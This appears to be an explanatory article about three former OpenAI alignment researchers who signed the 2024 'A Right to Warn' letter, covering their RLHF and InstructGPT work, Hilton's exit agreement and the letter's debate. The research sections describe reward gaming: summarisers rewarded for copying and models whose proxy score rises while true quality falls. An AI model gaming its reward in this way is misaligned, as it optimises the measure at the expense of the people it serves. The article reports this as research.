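# Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler: three former OpenAI researchers who signed "A Right to Warn"

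## The letter and the three researchers' work at OpenAI

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies. They asked the companies to let staff speak about the technology's risks without retaliation, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of earned pay. Eleven signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including four who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

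The signatories complained that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their own systems and have to share very little of it, while confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling anyone else. They asked for four commitments:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not answer such criticism by holding back money or equity that someone has already earned.
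2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

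The fourth principle goes furthest, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to go public.

Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed "A Right to Warn" by name. All three had worked at OpenAI on the technical problem of getting a language model to do what people want. Hilton had left under an exit agreement that restricted what he could say.

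### Their years at OpenAI

Ziegler was the first of the three to leave. He was an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. *Daniel Ziegler*, a staff biography from his later employer METR, also gives his time there as three years, spent "building RLHF and GPT-3". He worked on the alignment team, according to Filan (2022), who interviewed him a year or so later for the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Earlier, as a student at MIT, he researched formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended.

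Hilton trained in pure mathematics and has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, lists his subjects at OpenAI as learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The broadcaster NBC DFW reported that he worked there from 2018 to 2023. His publication list in the bibliographic database dblp, also titled *Jacob Hilton*, fits those dates. It includes a 2023 paper on scaling laws for reinforcement learning with John Schulman, his co-author on several OpenAI projects. Hilton also helped write TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human falsehoods.

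Wainwright was a physicist. His first publication listed in dblp, from 2012, is a program for computing phase transitions in the early universe. According to his career profile on The Org, he co-founded the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2014, was its chief technology officer until August 2021, and spent two years of that period as a research scientist at the Partnership on AI. There he and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, an environment for studying the unwanted side effects of an AI agent's actions. He joined OpenAI in September 2021 and worked on alignment.

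His leaving date is less certain. AIWI puts it in June 2024, but he signed the letter on 4 June as "formerly OpenAI", so he had left by then. Either he left in the first days of that month or AIWI's date is a little late.

### Learning from human comparisons

Ziegler's best-known paper from this period, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), set out a method that Wainwright and Hilton later helped to scale up. It addressed the problem that nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a cheerful sentence, though people can usually pick one out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns their choices into a training signal. Researchers had already tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and his co-authors applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

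The procedure has three stages.

1. The language model receives a prompt, $x$, and writes four possible continuations. A paid labeller chooses the best. The team had first tried asking for marks out of ten, and found that people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and a continuation $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Training pushes up the probability it gives to the continuation $y_b$ that the labeller actually picked:

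$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

3. The language model then practises. It writes a continuation, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

In the third stage the language model went through two million practice rounds, against at most 60,000 human labels. Nearly all of its feedback therefore came from the reward model and hardly any from a person. A reward model trained on ordinary text has no reason to be right about very strange text, and a language model that chases the score will drift towards whatever strange text happens to score well. So the team subtracted a penalty for drifting:

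$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would have written $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write it. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the original. For news summaries the team used $\beta = 0.1$, so a summary that had become a hundred times more likely than under the original model lost about 0.46 from its reward, on a scale where the original model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. The average of the logarithm over many outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. When the team dropped the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced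 gibberish like "easily easily easily".

With the penalty in place, the model could learn simple tasks from a small amount of human judgement. After it was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

When Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise text, the models became what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. In the news summaries, 98 per cent of the sentences were copies. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 84 per cent of the time for news and 96 per cent for Reddit posts. The team did not see this as a triumph. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so labellers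 in a hurry had probably rewarded it more than the researchers wanted. A simple program that copied the first three sentences of every text beat the trained model on both datasets.

In a worse accident in the same project, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest-rated text while keeping its English fluent. Labellers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit material, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They proposed letting any labeller halt a run, much as Toyota workers can stop production by pulling the Andon cord.

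### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a far larger model, and to requests from real customers. Wainwright, who had joined OpenAI about six months earlier, is one of the paper's primary authors. Hilton is a co-author but is not listed as a primary one. The paper cites Ziegler's paper as a model for its approach.

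About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these on some 13,000 prompts, a stage that Ziegler's basic recipe did not have. For the reward model they ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore imply somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, though pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and the team had to process them together to keep the reward model from overfitting. The loss function was

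$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of answers ranked, $y_w$ is the preferred answer of a pair, $y_l$ the other, and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means that the reward model expects a labeller to prefer that answer 73 per cent of the time.

The last stage was PPO with the same kind of drift penalty, now measured from the model that had imitated the contractors. Plain RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage. The authors called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning.

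Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, give or take three points, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should rest only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test Hilton had helped to write, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on the tests for social bias.

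Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They also acknowledged a mismatch between training and evaluation. In training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about. The reward models also made errors. In a test of how well they generalise, they predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from about 72 per cent of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other roughly as often, so there was little room to do better.

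### What happens when a model pushes too hard on the score

How much that matters depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reward model's score. Hilton took up this question with Leo Gao and John Schulman in the autumn of 2022. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

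Measuring the effect with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so the team instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or "gold" standard. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels to serve as imperfect proxies. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

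At first both scores rose. After a while the proxy kept climbing and the gold score turned down: the model's outputs were getting worse by the true standard while the number in view was still improving. The curves were regular enough to write down. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

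and for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one,

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the outputs are no better than the untrained model's. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, losing all its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, also held when tested on 60,000, which is evidence that it does more than describe the data used to fit it.

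Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, half of every apparent gain is still real, so the true score never falls. Since the true score did fall, either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the models were finding outputs on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

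Larger proxies and more data pushed the peak higher, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Ziegler's team had used a drift penalty to keep the model where the reward model's scores were valid, and the InstructGPT team had used one specifically to guard against over-optimisation. In these experiments, however, the penalty worked about as well as stopping early and gave no better gold score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings. A larger limitation is that the "truth" in the experiments was itself a neural network, with an architecture related to that of its proxies, so the paper is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for where the peak lies when people are the judges.

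The shape has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in some newer methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the Gao paper as its closest forerunner but points out that the earlier paper never found a law for how the effect changes with the number of comparisons.

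All of this work used models that are now several generations old. Reinforcement learning is still a main tool of alignment work at OpenAI, where alignment researchers have recently been training models to report their failures, including gaming the reward, after they answer.

### Where they are now, and what they were placed to see

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study the inner workings of neural networks. MATS and AIWI both call him its executive director, but ARC's team page lists him as a researcher. Both that page and Paul Christiano's personal site name Christiano as director. Hilton probably held the post for a time and gave it up. Christiano once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team and co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the InstructGPT paper. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls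 OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee.

Ziegler spent two years at Redwood Research, where he led work on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. He then led research on AI agents at METR, which tests what advanced models can do. He now works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, in a group AIWI calls Alignment Stress-Testing. His employment there was most recently confirmed in July 2026, when he appeared as an Anthropic employee on the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Future of Life Institute reported that the statement asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

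Wainwright's employer is not public. Based on his LinkedIn profile, AIWI lists him as a member of the technical staff at an undisclosed organisation since August 2024. His entry in the LLMpeople directory, last reviewed in April 2026, lists only his role as founder and AI adviser at Metaculus.

The three are strong witnesses on technical questions. They helped to build or measure the method that OpenAI used to control how its models behaved, and they published its successes as well as its failures, including labellers who rewarded copying, a training run that went wrong overnight, and a score that rose while quality fell. When one of them doubts that good test results prove a system safe, he can cite his own experiments. The papers do not show that any of them were present for decisions about when to release a model or how much to spend on safety, and an engineer's inside view of those matters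 has some value but is partial.

Ziegler left in 2021, before InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so he never worked at OpenAI after ChatGPT's success changed the company. Hilton and Wainwright were both there when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but Hilton had left by the end of 2023 and Wainwright by 4 June 2024. As far as the public record shows, none of them worked at OpenAI when it recapitalised in October 2025, and they have had to learn about its safety practices since then from outside.

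## Jacob Hilton's exit agreement and his release from it

When Hilton left OpenAI in 2023, he signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that he had agreed to this. News reports called it a gag order or an NDA, labels that combine three things that work differently.

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticise a company, even on the basis of public information, so a former employee would breach one by calling one of OpenAI's published safety reports sloppy. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to disclose a company's non-public information, even if the disclosure isn't critical, so she would breach one by telling a friend how impressive an unreleased model was. A company can threaten an employee's vested equity, meaning ownership units the employee has already earned, as a penalty for breaking either promise.

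Confidentiality agreements are common at technology companies. But according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), some OpenAI employees objected because the company had tied non-disparagement agreements to their shares.

### How the exit papers worked

In May 2024 the news site Vox published an exit letter and general release that OpenAI (2024) had written for a departing employee. Hilton's documents are about a year older, so they may be worded differently, but his description of what he signed fits the ones Vox published.

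Many OpenAI employees earned more in units than in salary, so they had a lot to lose. The process had four steps:

1. A new employee signed a grant agreement for the units. One line in it required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose the vested units. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, and staff seem to have paid the line little attention.
2. On leaving, the employee received a letter repeating that she had to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".
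3. The release came with its own, much shorter deadline. It was void unless she signed within seven days.
4. Besides the waiver of claims, the release contained a ban on criticism and a ban on revealing its terms.

The employee agreed not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Unlike a defamatory statement, a disparaging one can be true, so the ban also covered accurate criticism. It also protected OpenAI's officers, employees and investors, and it had no end date.

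She also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them told anyone else.

In return she kept the units she had already earned and got nothing more. If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages, its legal costs and the units themselves. She could therefore lose her equity either by refusing to sign or by signing and then speaking out.

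The agreement made exceptions for court orders, reports of sexual harassment and rights under US labour law that no contract can remove. The employee could also complain to a government agency, but gave up any money that might result. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They objected, among other things, to the waiver of the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers.

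### Hilton's account and the company's

In late May 2024, Hilton wrote on X that he had signed his exit agreement about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* quotes his posts. He had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise OpenAI, but the contract disappointed him because he thought it did not fit a company that promises to develop AI for everyone's benefit. He argued that the major AI companies have to protect people who want to speak out in the public interest.

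By then the agreements were no longer secret, largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague of Hilton's, had refused to sign one. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity, and he told the company that he thought the policy was unethical. He later signed "A Right to Warn" alongside Hilton.

On 17 May the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the lifetime ban on criticism. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her statement that "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it" and includes the response from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said the next day that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologised for the provision and, according to Gizmodo, said he "did not know this was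 happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and his team had caught it about a month before.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made those statements harder to believe. Altman had signed corporate documents that gave the company power over people's vested units. The exit letter with the 60-day warning carried the names of Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, and Kwon. A signature does not prove that someone read the document, and Altman's is easier to explain because chief executives sign many corporate papers. Kwon's is harder to explain because he was then general counsel and the warning is a plain sentence in a short letter.

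Employees questioned Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI told former staff, in a message seen by Bloomberg, that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also announced that it would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Hilton guessed that this exception covered only the group that left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Kwon apologised for the distress.

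OpenAI repeated to CNBC that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign, and Quartz also carried the statement. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence because OpenAI did not have to carry out the threat for it to work on Hilton, who signed because he believed he would otherwise lose his units.

Hilton confirmed that OpenAI had told him of his release, and he believed most former employees were in the same position. The Decoder wrote that the company had lifted his "confidentiality clauses", which is misleading because the announcement Hilton pointed to concerned non-disparagement and did not free anyone to disclose OpenAI's internal information.

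### What the release left in place

The promise about vested units was unconditional, but the promise about the agreements was less firm. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi collected several former employees' accounts of the emails they received, and the wording varied. William Saunders, another signatory of the Right to Warn letter, quoted a line stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention the company could later change. The parties to the 2024 release can also amend it only in a document they have both signed, so an email from one side is not enough. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, raised the same problem about her own email and called its legal status unclear.

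Still, OpenAI would have had difficulty going back on the release. An arbitrator would probably have little sympathy for a company that told former staff they were free to speak and then pursued one of them for speaking. The original agreement may not have been valid either. According to Barnes's legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. But to test this, a former employee would have had to go to private arbitration in San Francisco, pay half its costs, and risk paying OpenAI's legal fees if she lost.

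Some people whom OpenAI had released from their agreements were unsure whether they could say so. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that lifted only the bans on disparagement and on soliciting staff or business. He noticed that he still had a duty not to reveal that the agreement had ever existed, so he asked OpenAI for permission, which it gave. Saunders reasoned from his own email that if the company did not intend to enforce the agreement, it did not intend to enforce the secrecy clause inside it. Both readings are sensible because the two emails differed. Under the 2024 release, waiving one provision does not waive any other unless the company expressly says so, so anyone with an email like Schlatter's had reason to ask first.

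OpenAI's control over sales was a more serious gap. Its units did not trade on a market, so holders generally had to wait to sell them in a tender offer, which the company organised on terms it set. An employee could therefore keep every unit and still be unable to sell. Piper reported that when some departing employees objected to losing their units, OpenAI warned them instead that it might exclude them from future tender offers. In a report that thezvi quotes, CNBC found that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. One former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from a sale, and had received no answer when CNBC published. OpenAI said only that it did not expect to change its practice of offering everyone the same price.

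By the summer of 2024 the threat had weakened but not disappeared. Hilton wrote that "some legal ambiguity and additional avenues for retaliation" might remain, though he was optimistic that OpenAI would soon clear them up. The first principle of the Right to Warn letter, published twelve days after OpenAI's message, would close this gap for criticism over risk.

The release left Hilton's duty of confidentiality in full force. In it, "proprietary information" includes OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". Barnes pointed out that a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because a confidentiality agreement already covers anything a person observed inside the company. In her experience, confidentiality did more than the non-disparagement clause to keep safety criticism quiet. So did the informal power of the companies, which can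 become less supportive of a critic's research or make life harder for the critic's friends on staff.

### The dispute over "canaries"

People under the agreement could not say that they were, so outsiders could not tell who was still keeping quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that every former employee free of the clause should say so, so that the silence of the rest would stand out. The idea comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data, which the company takes down if it receives one.

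The authors estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and counted only five who had publicly reported their release. They worried most about those who now worked in AI policy or safety testing. One was Paul Christiano, Hilton's co-author on the InstructGPT paper, who was then at the US AI Safety Institute. They argued that nobody could trust such people to evaluate OpenAI while they had a legal duty not to do anything that might reduce its value.

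Hilton disagreed in the comments. He disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI and said he had been under one of the agreements until recently. He was also, in effect, defending people who had done what he had done. At first he wrote that someone in a policy or testing job already has good reason not to disparage companies in public, and that he would be surprised if the clause had constrained anyone's official work. After a reply, he conceded that this was too strong, but he maintained two objections. He wrote that it was "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to issue the agreements so widely, with such aggressive tactics and a ban on revealing them, given the technology it was developing.

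His first was about the text of the non-interference clause, which appears in the release next to the ban on criticism. In it, the employee agrees not to interfere with OpenAI's "relationship with" its staff, founders, suppliers, vendors or investors. The authors had taken this to forbid anything that might hurt the business. Hilton called that a wild misinterpretation. He thought the clause was meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. One of the authors replied that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that such a broad list seemed meant to protect even the company's valuation. On 1 June the authors added a note to the post setting out Hilton's view and saying that they were not lawyers and were not confident that he was wrong.

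The wording of the release supports Hilton's case. It refers to the employee's "non-solicitation" obligations, but no clause has that name, and only the non-interference sentence could plausibly contain them. This helps his case less than it might seem, because an evaluator who published a damning test of an OpenAI model would still have had to worry about the ban on disparagement, which made no exception for honest professional work. She could have argued that she meant to inform people, not to harm OpenAI's reputation, but she would have had to make that argument to an arbitrator.

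Hilton also objected to some commenters' view that it was a real breach of trust to sign the agreement, take a position of public responsibility and not disclose it. He thought this unfair without clear evidence that the clause had affected someone's decisions or statements. Many signatories had probably forgotten the clause or were prepared to ignore it, he wrote, and anyone who had sold their equity had less to fear. One commenter asked how such evidence could ever emerge, since someone holding back criticism looks the same as someone who has none. The test another commenter suggested was whether someone in a position of trust had said something bland about OpenAI and was later found to have known of a problem that only the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality, had stopped them from mentioning.

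Hilton has the stronger argument about individuals, since signing under financial pressure is weak evidence of how someone later did their job. But his critics are right that the public could not rely on officials whose obligations to OpenAI were secret. Hilton came close to agreeing when he proposed that people who take up independent leadership posts should state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations, and that there should be a consistent policy on selling equity.

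They also disagreed about how many people OpenAI had released. One participant suspected that the company had left out important people. Piper replied that she was quite confident it had not, apart from those with mutual clauses. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand had all later told her they were free, and nobody had contacted her to say otherwise. Hilton thought most people kept quiet about their release because they were still deciding what to say, did not want their names attached to a controversy, or had never wanted to criticise OpenAI and did not think their own case important.

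### Wainwright and Ziegler

The canaries post and the discussion below it do not mention Wainwright or Ziegler, and it is unclear what either of them signed on leaving. Both left after 2019, when OpenAI introduced the equity provision, so they probably faced the same choice as Hilton if they held vested units. However, OpenAI does not seem to have offered the agreement to everyone who left in those years. Wainwright may also not have faced that choice if he left in the first days of June 2024, because OpenAI had already announced that it was removing non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

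## Why each of them signed, and the objections

Hilton explained his reasons most fully, in a June 2024 thread on X that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces. He argued that the public can hold AI companies to their own commitments only if it is confident that employees can speak out without retaliation.

### Hilton's argument

Hilton wrote that AI companies reassure people mainly by making voluntary public commitments, but that outsiders have no good way to check whether a company keeps them and the company has no incentive to be open about it. Employees are better placed to know, but one who realises that the company has broken a commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself". Her confidentiality agreement stops her from going public, and there may be no anonymous way to report something that isn't a crime. If she goes public anyway, the company can fire her and sue her for damages.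 He concluded that every company building the most advanced models should promise not to retaliate against staff who responsibly disclose concerns about risk.

His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published commitments on testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. He called it "well-drafted and thorough", but he worried that OpenAI is under great commercial pressure and that the teams who carry out the framework may have little recourse if they get too little time. Suppose the testers need a month before a launch and get a week. They run the tests they have time for, and OpenAI publishes the results, but readers cannot tell how much more the testers wanted to do. The testers cannot tell them, because OpenAI's internal practices are confidential too.

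Until shortly before Hilton wrote, employees who broke confidentiality also risked their equity. Under the agreements they signed on joining OpenAI, they could lose vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included such a breach. This clause was separate from the one in the exit papers and applied to people who still worked there. Hilton noted that OpenAI had retracted it and wrote that "they deserve credit for this". Employees could still be fired and sued.

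A year later, Hilton's example looked less hypothetical. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models. A short test doesn't necessarily break a commitment, and a newspaper report is weaker evidence than a document. Still, the public learned about the timetable from a newspaper, which is roughly what his argument would predict.

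The argument's last step is its weakest. Even if all the premises are true, protecting employees who speak out is only one solution. An auditor or regulator with the power to inspect a company could also check whether it keeps its commitments, without anyone having to publish secrets. The signatories partly allowed for this in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where they argued for relying on employees because effective government oversight was absent. If that oversight improves, the public will have less need for what Hilton asked for.

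### Ziegler's and Wainwright's reasons

Ziegler helped to organise the letter and gave interviews about it on the day it came out. *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (O’Brien, Associated Press) quotes him as saying that AI development is "moving fast" and that there are strong incentives "to barrel ahead without adequate caution". He worried that the race to sell the technology was pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks. Ziegler, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, also told CNN (*OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’*, 2024) that it is "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company takes its safety commitments. Hilton had made the same point.

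He also told the Associated Press that he had not been afraid to speak up internally when he worked at OpenAI. This makes him a more believable critic, since he had no obvious grievance, but it also means he can't testify to a fear of retaliation from his own experience. He was inferring that raising concerns would be harder once the company was under more commercial pressure, and he left before he could see whether that was true.

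Ziegler said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight and transparency, which he thought might also increase public trust. O'Brien noted that several signatories, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement particularly interested in catastrophic risks from AI. Ziegler replied that the group was also concerned about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and the manipulation of the public. Hilton wrote that the problem was not specific to one type of harm, and he hoped for support from fairness researchers and open-source developers as well as people worried about catastrophe.

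Wainwright's reasons are harder to establish because the main evidence is second-hand. According to AIWI, he left OpenAI saying publicly that his faith in its nonprofit structure had "significantly waned". He doubted that the board could control the for-profit subsidiary and put the mission ahead of profits. AIWI gives no source for the quotation, so its exact date is unclear, and he may have said it after he signed.

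The statement also explains why Wainwright lost confidence in OpenAI, which is related to, but not the same as, why he thought employees needed protection. The nonprofit's board was supposed to restrain the business. In November 2023, while Wainwright worked there, the board fired Sam Altman. Altman returned five days later, and most of the old board then left, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* If the board cannot restrain the company, an employee achieves little by taking a concern to it. The signatories made a related point when they wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough, and Wainwright returned to the subject in a 2025 court brief.

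The three would therefore want different things from OpenAI. A believable promise not to retaliate would answer most of Hilton's argument. It would do less for Ziegler, who was concerned about competition between companies and would want OpenAI's rivals to make the same promise. Wainwright would still doubt the board, even if employees could approach it safely. In these statements, none of them accused OpenAI of breaking a particular commitment. Daniel Kokotajlo, the letter's other organiser, was harsher and said he quit because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

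### Achiam's objection

The fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort, drew the strongest criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories on X that it would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy". He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but argued that releasing an AI company's confidential information can be dangerous however good the motive. He said the signatories could have asked for protection only for discussions of risk that reveal nothing confidential.

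He also thought the letter would damage trust. He wrote that staff at the leading companies had always been free to talk publicly about the dangers of AI, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. If safety researchers announced that they might break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. This is a serious objection, because researchers left out of those meetings have little chance of stopping a bad launch.

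Achiam was right that the principle relied heavily on individual judgement, but "carte blanche" is an exaggeration. The signatories wanted staff to try an adequate anonymous process first, and they accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say, however, who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, which in practice leaves the decision to the employee. By their standard, OpenAI did not have an adequate process in June 2024, so its staff could have gone public straight away.

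According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ziegler replied that the letter was meant to get such a process created and actually used. On this reading, the freedom to publish is partly meant to pressure companies, and a company that dislikes it can restrict it by building a channel that staff trust. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI probably wouldn't build one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

OpenAI's staff had some reason to distrust the existing ways to raise concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety there, said that the company reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about poor security and later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. The claims about the memo are only Aschenbrenner's account, but Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner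 made them.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's point about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. That is good evidence that people will tolerate an objector, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate someone who might publish what she heard. Hilton's experience is more damaging to Achiam's account of a culture with "just one red line", because the general release he signed in 2023 also forbade criticism based on public information. Achiam was describing current staff, but those who expected to leave one day also had to think about their equity.

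Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial and that the fourth went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. In his view, nobody could rely on a company's promise not to retaliate over leaked secrets, and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. Beyond that, he thought an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences if the danger is grave enough. He called this "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". Ideally, he wrote, a regulator would receive the information in confidence.

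Relying on conscience is a problem because few people will give up a large sum of money for it. The equity that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Hilton, by his own account, signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement to keep his equity. There are probably more people like Hilton, and an arrangement that depends on people like Kokotajlo will miss most of what the others know. Mowshowitz's regulator is the better idea because it would let employees report a danger without publishing secrets or giving up their savings.

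### The shortage of specific allegations

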